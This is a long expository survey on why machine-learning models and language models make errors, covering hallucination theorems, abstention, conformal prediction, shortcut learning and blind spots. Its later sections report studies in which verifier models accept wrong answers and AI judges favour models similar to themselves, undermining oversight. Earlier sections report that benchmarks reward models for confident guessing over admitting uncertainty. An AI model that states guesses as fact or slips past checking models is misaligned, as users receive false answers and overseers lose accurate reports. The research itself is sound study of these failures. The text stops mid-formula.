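Two well-known theorems may seem to rule out exact success. One is the no-free-lunch theorem, which *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. The training examples show whether six of the kinds are tasty, and the learner has to predict whether the other two are.

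The two remaining kinds have four possible combinations of answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one case. Its average error is therefore 1/2, the same as random guessing. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the general result that, averaged over all possible distributions, no classifier does better than guessing.

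This average gives every possible pattern of answers equal weight. The six known kinds then reveal nothing about the other two, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Real tasks are more regular. If tastiness depends on just one of the three features, only six of the 256 possible patterns remain. The six examples are enough to identify the right one, so the learner can predict the other two kinds with certainty.

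The No Free Lunch theorem establishes that no learner succeeds at everything without some preference among the rules that fit its data. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) measures a learner's performance by how well the learner matches the tasks that actually occur. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some learners do better than others if simple rules get more weight than complicated ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share much structure and that the preferences of neural networks suit that structure well.

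A learner with suitable preferences can still get every input of a particular task right. The number-comparison example is a more serious obstacle to exact learning than the no-free-lunch theorem, because "greater than" and "greater than or equal" are about equally simple, and a preference for simple rules does not help the learner choose between them.

### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use an argument from the theory of computation. In ordinary use, a hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Xu and colleagues use the word for any answer that differs from the single right one. They imagine a numbered list of all models of some kind, for example all those whose running time grows no faster than a power of the input's length. The list includes each model at every stage of its training. They also number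 all possible inputs, and then construct a "truth" that contradicts model 1 on input 1, model 2 on input 2, and so on:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Constructed truth | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once, at its entry on the diagonal. With more than two possible answers, the correct answer for each input can be chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so that each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that every language model will hallucinate on some queries, however large or well trained it is.

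The argument assumes that the right answers may follow any computable function, including one designed to contradict every model on the list on at least one input. Addition cannot be such a function, because a program that adds correctly runs fast enough to be on the list. The argument therefore shows that no model can learn every task, but it does not rule out a model that learns a particular task exactly.

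Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing power. They also note that their most general theorem does not apply if a model gets information from elsewhere, such as a search engine or a calculator. A model can avoid errors by refusing to answer.

Some tasks exceed a model's computing power. Listing all strings of n letters, each either a or b, takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so a model with a more limited running time must fail once n is large enough. Xu and colleagues tested five models on this task, the newest from April 2024, and none produced the full list for n = 7. The theorem does not explain these failures, because that list has only 128 strings and is much shorter than the longest text each model could handle.

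A model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still rarely make a mistake. Suppose the number 1 turns up with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is wrong on every number above 30 fails on infinitely many inputs, but its probability of error is about one in a billion.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough correct training data can make the average error as small as desired, even for the ground truths that Xu and colleagues constructed. The proof uses a program that memorises the training answers and returns an empty reply to anything else. The program is impractical because the data it needs grows exponentially with input length, but the proof shows that the diagonal argument sets no lower limit on average error. Suzuki and colleagues conclude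 that when errors cause practical problems, the reason is the data or the training method.

### Should developers aim for exactness?

György and colleagues argue that developers of reasoning systems should aim for exact learning instead of good average scores. One of several objections they discuss is that present methods keep improving without any change of goal, as with the recent rapid rise in scores on *Humanity's Last Exam*. They accept that developers who keep adding data wherever a model fails might eventually assemble a teaching set, or at least produce models that seem logically coherent for nearly all practical purposes.

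Testing a model on new benchmarks resembles Angluin's equivalence queries, in which a teacher either accepts the learner's hypothesis as correct or gives a counterexample. Each benchmark failure serves as a counterexample, but finding no failures doesn't prove the model correct, as the teacher's acceptance would. The model's average error could keep falling for years while it still gets every tie wrong.

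Many applications can tolerate such rare errors. Suzuki and colleagues point to data compression, where engineers accept a tiny risk of losing information because avoiding it would take much more space. György and colleagues reply that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could cause a catastrophe, and that this matters more as people let AI systems act with less supervision. Errors on ties also stop being rare if someone can submit ties on purpose.

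Exactness is also hard to confirm, because even a task that takes two 32-bit numbers has too many possible inputs to check one by one. György and colleagues answer that a training method can produce an exact model even if nobody can confirm that the model is exact, and that a mathematical proof may sometimes replace checking every input.

A developer could instead leave the exact part of the work to a conventional program. In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, a learned model suggests proof steps and a conventional program checks them, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. This works well when the problem is already in a formal language. If it is in ordinary language, a learned model usually has to translate it first, and the translation may be wrong, in which case even a flawless proof answers a different question from the one the user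 asked. György and colleagues cite Goedel-Prover, a theorem-proving system from early 2025, whose translations were correct for 76% of problems similar to its training data and 46% of less familiar ones.

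## Can a model avoid errors by saying "I don't know"?

A model that cannot find the right answer can abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". A model that always abstains never makes a false statement, so errors are avoidable in principle. But such a model is useless, and it is not "always correct" in the strongest sense, which requires a right answer to every valid input. A useful model would abstain only on the inputs it would otherwise get wrong. Some methods guarantee this under strong assumptions about the task, and others limit how often the model errs on average. The methods in common use still let through confident wrong answers.

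### Why training on true statements produces false ones

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The paper proves that training can cause such errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds new experiments.

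The proof concerns base models. A base model has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, and it assigns a probability to every possible statement. Kalai and colleagues use these probabilities to build a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements in its test are true ones from the source of the training data. The other half are false ones, picked at random from all plausible false statements. The classifier accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The result is:

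err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces a false statement.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid statements.
- δ is the difference between two probabilities: that the model produces a statement the classifier accepts, and that the source of the training data does.

The classifier can go wrong in two ways. It may accept a false statement, which happens when the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so an accepted one contributes at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The classifier may also reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. If δ is small, the model produces rejected statements about as often as the source does. But the true ones have a combined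 probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, so most of the rejected statements it produces must be false.

Suppose a model doesn't know which day of the year a person was born. Of the 365 possible statements, 364 are false. The model gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. The classifier is wrong only about the true statement, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. With δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum error of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

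The first stage of training tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, multiplying the model's probabilities for all accepted statements by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training should find such a simple improvement. A model with a small δ is calibrated in the weak sense that it produces the accepted statements, taken together, about as often as they really occur.

### Facts that appear only once

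Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from the birthdays of other people, so a model that has not seen it can only guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts the training data miss from the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. For N training examples, they prove that with probability at least 99%,

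err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so the minimum is about 19% minus δ. The bound is close to the best possible, because there is a calibrated learner whose error is at most about 20% in this case.

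The errors come from facts missing from the data, and the facts that appear once only help estimate how many are missing. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a collection are the only ones of their species in it, the next one caught has about a 20% chance of being from a new species.

Country capitals appear so often in training data that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Book and article titles also tend to appear many times, but language models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such titles less reliably than a database would.

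Some models cannot represent the right rule. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, chooses each word from the two before it. It cannot reliably complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind" and both sentences are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

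### Errors are avoidable for a model that stays silent

These lower bounds apply to base models, and later training can change how a model answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a calculator and a database of answers could answer a fixed set of questions and reply "I don't know" to all others. It would make no errors, but its δ would be large because it would no longer imitate the source of its training data. The diagonal argument does not rule out such a system either, since it concerns models that must answer every input. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, concludes in its summary *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered.

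Giving up calibration is not enough by itself. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the total probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. They assume that all the training data are true, so a model can only hallucinate if it innovates. They also prove a near-converse under two further assumptions. True statements must be rare, with at most K of them, and the training data must give no hint about which unseen statements are true. If |U| is the number of unseen statements, then with probability at least 1 − η,

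hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(η|U|))

For example, suppose there are at most a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones. With η = 0.01, the factor in brackets is 0.9999. With 99% probability, a model that produces unseen statements 10% of the time would produce false ones almost 10% of the time. Earlier work by Kalai and Vempala gave a similar limit under the same assumptions, but that limit weakened as the training data grew. The new limit applies to any amount of data, whether or not the model is calibrated.

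The second assumption excludes tasks with a rule that a model could learn. For example, a model that has learned to add can correctly state sums that were not in its training data. The result therefore applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, for which a model without outside information can only repeat what it has seen, abstain or guess. Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews. The more new text a model produced, the more of its output human and AI judges rejected as not being a review. This relationship held even though the experiment violated one of the theory's assumptions, but it is unclear whether it also holds for current language models.

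### Avoiding invalid output or covering all valid output

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies what a model gives up when it avoids errors. The model sees only valid examples and must produce new valid outputs. It is consistent if, given enough examples, it stops producing invalid outputs. It has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid output it has not seen.

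A number puzzle shows how the two aims conflict. Suppose the valid outputs are either all positive whole numbers or all except one, and the model sees more and more valid numbers in random order. It can become consistent by always outputting the second-smallest number it has not seen. If a number is excluded, the model will eventually have seen every smaller number, so the excluded number will be the smallest unseen one and the second-smallest will be valid. Breadth is harder because it requires determining whether a missing number is excluded or has just not appeared yet, which no finite set of valid examples can show.

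Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the conflict arises whenever a learner cannot eventually identify the set of valid outputs from valid examples alone, which is true of most interesting collections of candidate sets. A model with both properties could produce exactly the valid outputs it had not seen. A learner could then check whether an output was valid by working out whether the model could produce it, and use these checks to identify the valid set, which contradicts the assumption that it cannot. The proof covers any model that generates text piece by piece, as language models do. Under an extra stability condition, the conflict remains even if the model may miss a finite number of valid outputs.

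The conflict disappears if the examples also include invalid outputs labelled as invalid. In the puzzle, the excluded number would eventually appear with that label. Feedback on wrong answers in later training provides similar information. The theorem is about covering an infinite set exactly, so it does not determine how often a practical model must abstain.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

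Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave a little, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release, which can favour models that guess.

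Two older OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it guesses more often, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini also answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

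Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if the model's confidence c is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer.

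Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but most tests that use them do not include the penalty in the prompt. If the penalty is stated, a single model can guess when it is small and abstain when it is large. However, people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers, so a good score on such a test does not show that the model judges the seriousness of an error well in ordinary use.

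### How well models know when to abstain

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check on four models that were then among the strongest. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
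|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Even with the check, about a quarter of the answers that GPT-5 still gave were wrong.

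The models were also poor at identifying which questions they could answer correctly. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has more recent results from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test's net score counts a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0. Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrong. If each wrong answer counted as −3, it would still score about 43 out of 100, well above the 0 that a model would get by always abstaining.

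The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Claude Fable 5.2 the rate is roughly 12 out of 21 (57%), so when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is next at 8%. A low rate does not require much knowledge, since a model that always abstained would score 0%.

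Newer models do not always abstain more. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. But of the questions it did not get right, it answered 72.6% wrongly instead of abstaining, up from 63.6%. Wrong answers also rose, from about 22% to 24% of all questions, so the net score did not change. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the older model would have scored higher.

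### Answering only where all the remaining rules agree

A learner can also abstain without estimating its own confidence. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, proposed a learner that may say "I don't know" but is never wrong when it answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification*, analysed how often such a learner can answer. It works as follows:

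1. Start with a class of candidate rules.
2. Discard every rule that contradicts a training example.
3. For a new input, work out the answer that each remaining rule gives.
4. If all the answers agree, give that answer. Otherwise, abstain.

If the class contains the right rule and every training label is correct, no example can eliminate that rule. When all the remaining rules agree on an answer, the right rule is among them, so the answer must be right. This guarantee holds for every input the learner answers, however rare and whatever the input distribution.

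Abstaining solves the earlier problem of learning to compare two numbers from examples without ties. The candidate rules, "greater than" and "greater than or equal", disagree only on ties, so the learner abstains on those and answers all other pairs correctly.

The share of inputs that a learner answers is its coverage. For a class of M rules and n random training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − γ,

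coverage ≥ 1 − (M ln 2 + ln(1/γ))/n

With 100 rules, a million examples and γ = 0.01, the learner answers at least 99.99% of inputs. But the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of rules. For an ordinary guarantee on average error, it grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rules. A neural network can represent so many rules that this formula guarantees nothing.

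Coverage can fall to almost zero, as in Angluin's task of finding the one string whose right answer is "yes". If the strings have 100 binary digits, any unseen string could still be the special one after a million "no" examples. The remaining rules therefore disagree on every unseen string, and the learner answers only the million strings it has already seen, out of about 10³⁰. If the inputs were points on a continuous line, a random new input would have zero probability of matching an old one, so coverage would be exactly zero. Some larger classes allow much better coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that coverage approaches 100% for linear classifiers if the inputs come from a mixture of a finite number of normal distributions.

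The guarantee fails if the correct rule is missing from the class. Suppose the intended rule is "greater than or equal", except that the answer is always 0 when the right-hand number is 0. Both candidate rules give 1 when comparing 5 with 0, so the learner wrongly outputs 1. An incorrect label, like those in MNIST, can have the same effect by eliminating the correct rule.

### Conformal prediction

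Conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, does not require the right rule to be in a known class. Instead of a single answer, it gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A common version needs a trained model and some labelled examples that the model did not train on, called calibration examples. For a digit reader, 999 calibration images and a target of 95%, the steps are:

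1. For each calibration image, take 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct digit. This score is high when the model considers the correct digit unlikely.
2. Sort the 999 scores from lowest to highest and take the 950th as the cut-off. In general, with n examples and an allowed failure rate α, the cut-off is score number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new image, calculate the same kind of score for each of the ten digits.
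4. Put every digit whose score does not exceed the cut-off into the set.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.9, so the set includes every digit the model gives a probability of at least 10%. A clear 7 might produce a set containing only 7. A mark halfway between a 4 and a 9, with probabilities of 55% and 42%, would produce a set containing both.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its correct digit is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. There is therefore a 95% probability that it is among the lowest 950, in which case the set includes the correct digit. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument applies to any model, but a poor model produces large sets that are of little use.

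A developer could use this method to make the model abstain unless the set contains a single digit. But the 95% guarantee applies to all images together, not to just the ones the model answers. If half of the images produce a single-digit set, all of the failures could fall in that half, making 10% of the answers wrong.

### Why small groups can remain unprotected

The failures could also all fall on one kind of image. If 5% of the images come from writers with an unusual style, the sets could omit the correct digit for all of those images and still reach 95% overall. A stronger guarantee would apply the 95% rate to each individual input.

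*The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Foygel Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, 2021) explains why no useful method can promise this without assumptions about the distribution. It builds on earlier proofs for tasks where the answer is a number and no exact input is likely to occur twice. In such tasks, any method whose ranges are guaranteed to contain the right answer 95% of the time for each input, under every possible distribution, must give ranges of infinite average length. The reason resembles the problem with ties. The answers could follow a different pattern in a tiny region around the new input, where there are probably no available examples. Since the guarantee must hold in that case too, the method cannot safely exclude any answer.

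The researchers then consider a weaker guarantee, which covers every group above a certain share of the inputs. A crude method achieves this by aiming for a much higher success rate overall. To guarantee a 95% success rate in every group that makes up at least 1% of inputs, it allows an overall failure rate of only 5% × 1% = 0.05%. Even if all the failures fall in one such group, they affect at most 5% of it. The researchers prove that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

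The amount of data this requires grows quickly as groups get smaller. At an overall failure rate of 0.05%, the method needs at least 1,999 calibration examples before it can exclude any answer. For groups that make up 0.01% of inputs, it needs at least 199,999, and the sets may still be too large to be useful.

A developer who knows which group to worry about can collect calibration examples from that group and set a separate cut-off for it, so that the 95% guarantee holds within the group. But with a blind spot, the developer often does not know which group needs its own examples.

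### High-confidence errors

Confidence thresholds, comparisons of repeated answers and the usual form of conformal prediction all rely on the model's own behaviour to show that an answer may be wrong. None of them flags a high-confidence error, a wrong answer that the model rates as very likely right. Raising the threshold first removes the answers the model is less sure about, many of which may be correct. A model that is wrong at 99% confidence will still answer when the threshold is 75%, and will lose the 3 points for a wrong answer.

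Calibration is also an average, so good calibration does not rule out such errors. If a model gives 10,000 answers at 99% confidence and 9,900 are right, its confidence is accurate overall. But the 100 errors could all be on one kind of input, and the model might be wrong on that kind every time. Someone who asks only about that kind of input would then get only wrong answers, each at 99% confidence.

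Comparing repeated answers can also miss errors, such as those on the easy questions that GPT-6.2 Astra got wrong in every run. A wrong answer looks reliable when the model gives it every time. Detecting such an error requires evidence from outside the model, such as a correct label from a targeted search for confident mistakes, or a proof that a separate program can check.

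## Why do blind spots survive training and ordinary testing?

Training corrects errors that show up in the training data, and a test counts errors that show up in the test data. Both can miss a blind spot if the inputs that trigger it are very rare, or if a wrong rule happens to give right answers on all the data that developers collect. A checker that makes the same mistakes as the model can also miss it. A bigger test helps when the inputs are rare, but not when every test has the same gap.

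### Rare inputs

Suppose that one input in 10,000 belongs to a slice, a subset of the data whose members share a property, such as photographs of old cars. If a model gets the whole slice wrong, its average accuracy drops by only 0.01 percentage points. On a random test of 10,000 items, the score of a model that is right 95% of the time typically varies by about 0.2 points by chance, some 20 times as much.

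The probability that the test also contains no old cars at all is (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it contains one, that adds one wrong answer to about 500 others, and nobody has any reason to think the car's age caused it. The chance that the test contains three or more, which might be enough to suggest a pattern, is about 8%.

A million training examples would include about 100 old cars, perhaps enough to learn from, but many kinds of input are far rarer. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that natural data have a long tail, with a few common kinds of input and many rare ones. Some rare kinds appear only once in the training data, and a learning algorithm cannot distinguish these lone examples from labelling mistakes. Feldman proved that when the tail is long enough, the algorithm must memorise them to get close to the best possible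 average accuracy. Memorising them does not help with kinds that are missing from the training data.

Rarity also affects language models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained copies of the same models from different random starting points and compared their predictions. The copies came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. Where the copies disagree, chance has partly decided what they learned, though agreement does not prove that a prediction is right.

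### Shortcuts that give right answers

A blind spot can also come from a misleading pattern in the data. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that separates cats from dogs. If its training photographs include no black cats, it may mistake a black cat for a dog. If grass appears mostly behind dogs, it may also mistake a cat on grass for a dog. Using grass as a shortcut would still improve the classifier's score on a test with the same kind of photographs.

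Geirhos and colleagues collected many such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The same year, D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem, underspecification, in which one training procedure can produce many different rules with about the same test score. For example, "greater than" and "greater than or equal" get the same score on any test without ties. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random starting point, and found that the models did about equally well on the standard test but differed on tests of unusual conditions. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that medical imaging researchers need stronger evidence before they call one model better than another, because even copies of a single model vary.

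Recent models that accept both text and images also use shortcuts. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the pictures from six tests of visual understanding. Four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses and some from legitimate knowledge, since a medical question may describe the patient's symptoms. Even so, the original scores are a much poorer measure of how well the models read images than they appear to be.

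In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cues behind such results in medical multiple-choice questions. Across 13 configurations of open models, accuracy averaged 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. The correct option was sometimes noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When the researchers edited 306 questions to remove this difference, accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The edits might have made the questions harder for some other reason, but the models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, which suggests that length had influenced their choices.

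A model can also use sentence structure as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained three sizes of the open language model OLMo-2 on facts from several subject areas, such as countries and film genres. Each area had its own sentence pattern, with wording that gave no hint of the subject. The largest version completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another area. The smallest version fell from 93% to 42%. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the largest version still gave the original answer 93% of the time.

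Shaib and colleagues had put this regularity into the data deliberately, so they also looked for the effect in data that OLMo-2 had already trained on. When classifying texts as positive or negative, the middle-sized version scored 85% with familiar patterns and 48% with unfamiliar ones. The gap probably exaggerates the effect, because a pattern counted as familiar only if the model had already given the right answer with it.

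### Tests with the same gaps as the training data

Developers often collect one dataset and split it at random into training and test examples. Any case missing from the dataset is then missing from both parts, and a misleading pattern in the dataset appears in both.

In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built an extreme example from real chest X-rays. They selected training images so that every enlarged heart was X-rayed from the front and every healthy heart from the back. All the disease labels were correct. The model scored 97.9% on held-out images with the same pattern and about 40% on images with the pattern reversed. A model that used only the direction of the X-ray would have scored close to zero on the reversed images, so this one had probably also learned something about hearts.

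The shared pattern can be much harder to notice. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA, a large collection of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it outperformed all the large image-reading models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could use only general knowledge and patterns in the questions and answers, so the training and test sets must have shared many of these patterns.

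A test can also omit a whole type of answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) includes a block of questions that ask only about findings that are present, so the right answer is always yes. A text-only model scored 91.8% on this block, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B, which received the images. On a larger set where 52% of the right answers were no, the text-only model scored 57.5%. A few questions with the answer no could have exposed the problem, while even ten times as many with the answer yes would not have.

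### Learning that settles on a false judgment

Developers also watch the training loss, which measures how far a model's outputs are from the answers in the training data. A loss that falls and then levels off usually suggests training is going well. Zhang and colleagues call learning "stable but wrong" when it proceeds normally or settles down but the result stays far from the truth.

One experiment continued training a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on school mathematics problems, with the final answers multiplied by 1.25 wherever a problem mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions. The training loss fell from 0.24 to 0.007, but accuracy on these problems dropped from 67% to about 6%. On other problems, it fell only from 77% to about 70%. A model can be expected to learn the wrong answers it trains on, but the training loss did not reveal the errors.

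A model that chooses its own data can get stuck in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues had a program search a simulated space for the best outcome, using its current predictions to choose each new experiment. In the 19 runs they selected for study, the program ranked a broad, easily reached region, A, above a narrow, remote region, B, although B was better. The researchers then built a matching simulation with exactly the same past observations, but in which A was better. The program's data therefore could not distinguish the two situations.

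New observations corrected the ranking only if they came from the right place. The table shows how many of the 19 runs each kind of evidence corrected.

| Observations added | From random places | From near region B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | 0 | 19 |
| 10 | 0 | 19 |

None of these additions overturned the correct ranking in the matching simulation.

Targeted evidence also worked better for an image classifier. The researchers added a small patch to the training images of cars, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with cars. Adding the patch to test images of other objects changed 33.5% of its predictions, compared with 1.2% for a classifier trained without the patch. Further training on correctly labeled images of other objects reduced the 33.5% to about 10% when those images had the patch, but only to about 25% when they didn't.

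In both experiments, the researchers knew the error in advance, so they knew what evidence would correct it. Someone facing an unknown blind spot doesn't know what evidence to look for. Random observations failed in all 19 runs, which suggests that collecting more data without a target may be a poor substitute for that knowledge.

### Errors that a checker accepts

Many developers use one language model to check another. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, study a money-saving system of this kind:

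1. A small, cheap model, called the student, answers every question.
2. Another model, called the verifier, accepts or rejects each answer without seeing the correct one.
3. Users receive the accepted answers. For the rejected ones, they receive an answer from a stronger model, called the teacher.
4. The student trains on the teacher's corrections, with the aim of needing fewer of them in the next round.

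Let q be the share of the student's answers that are wrong, and β the share of those wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Then:

error rate for users = qβ + (share of all questions where the teacher replaces a rejected answer with a wrong one)

Suppose that q starts at 20%, β is 40% and the teacher is always right. Users then receive wrong answers to 8% of their questions. The verifier catches the student's errors on another 12%, and the student trains on the corrections. If this training removed every error the verifier can catch and no others, users would still receive wrong answers to 8% of their questions, and the verifier would no longer reject any wrong answers.

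Rajput and colleagues conjecture that the users' error rate levels off at about q₀β₀, the value of qβ before training. They treat q₀β₀ as an approximate upper limit because learning from the corrections may also remove some errors that the verifier accepts.

The researchers measured β on mathematics problems whose answers they knew but hid from the verifier. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, β was 12% for a student with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 55% for one with 14 billion. The differences among the three largest students were within the margin of error. Stronger students' mistakes seem to be more convincing. But stronger students also make fewer mistakes, so a higher β does not necessarily mean that more wrong answers reach users.

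A better verifier reduced β on harder problems from 42% to about 5%, but it rejected 46% of the student's answers although only 39% were wrong. Each rejection sends a question to the expensive teacher, and this removes much of the saving.

Rajput and colleagues also ran the full training loop. The verifier's estimate of the users' error rate stayed at about 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This result comes from a single training run, but the gap is large, and an operator who relied on the verifier's estimate would have missed it.

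The predicted floor remains untested on real language models, because training on the corrections made every student worse. In a simulation where the student improved, q₀β₀ was 33%, and the users' error rate levelled off at 25%. With a perfect verifier, the error rate reached zero. Some floor was almost certain to appear, because the simulated verifier had, by design, a region where it accepted everything. Using four verifiers with independent blind regions lowered the floor to 14%. Real models offer less protection, because their errors are far from independent.

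### Errors that different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match 33% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

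Shared errors make a panel of judges less useful than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

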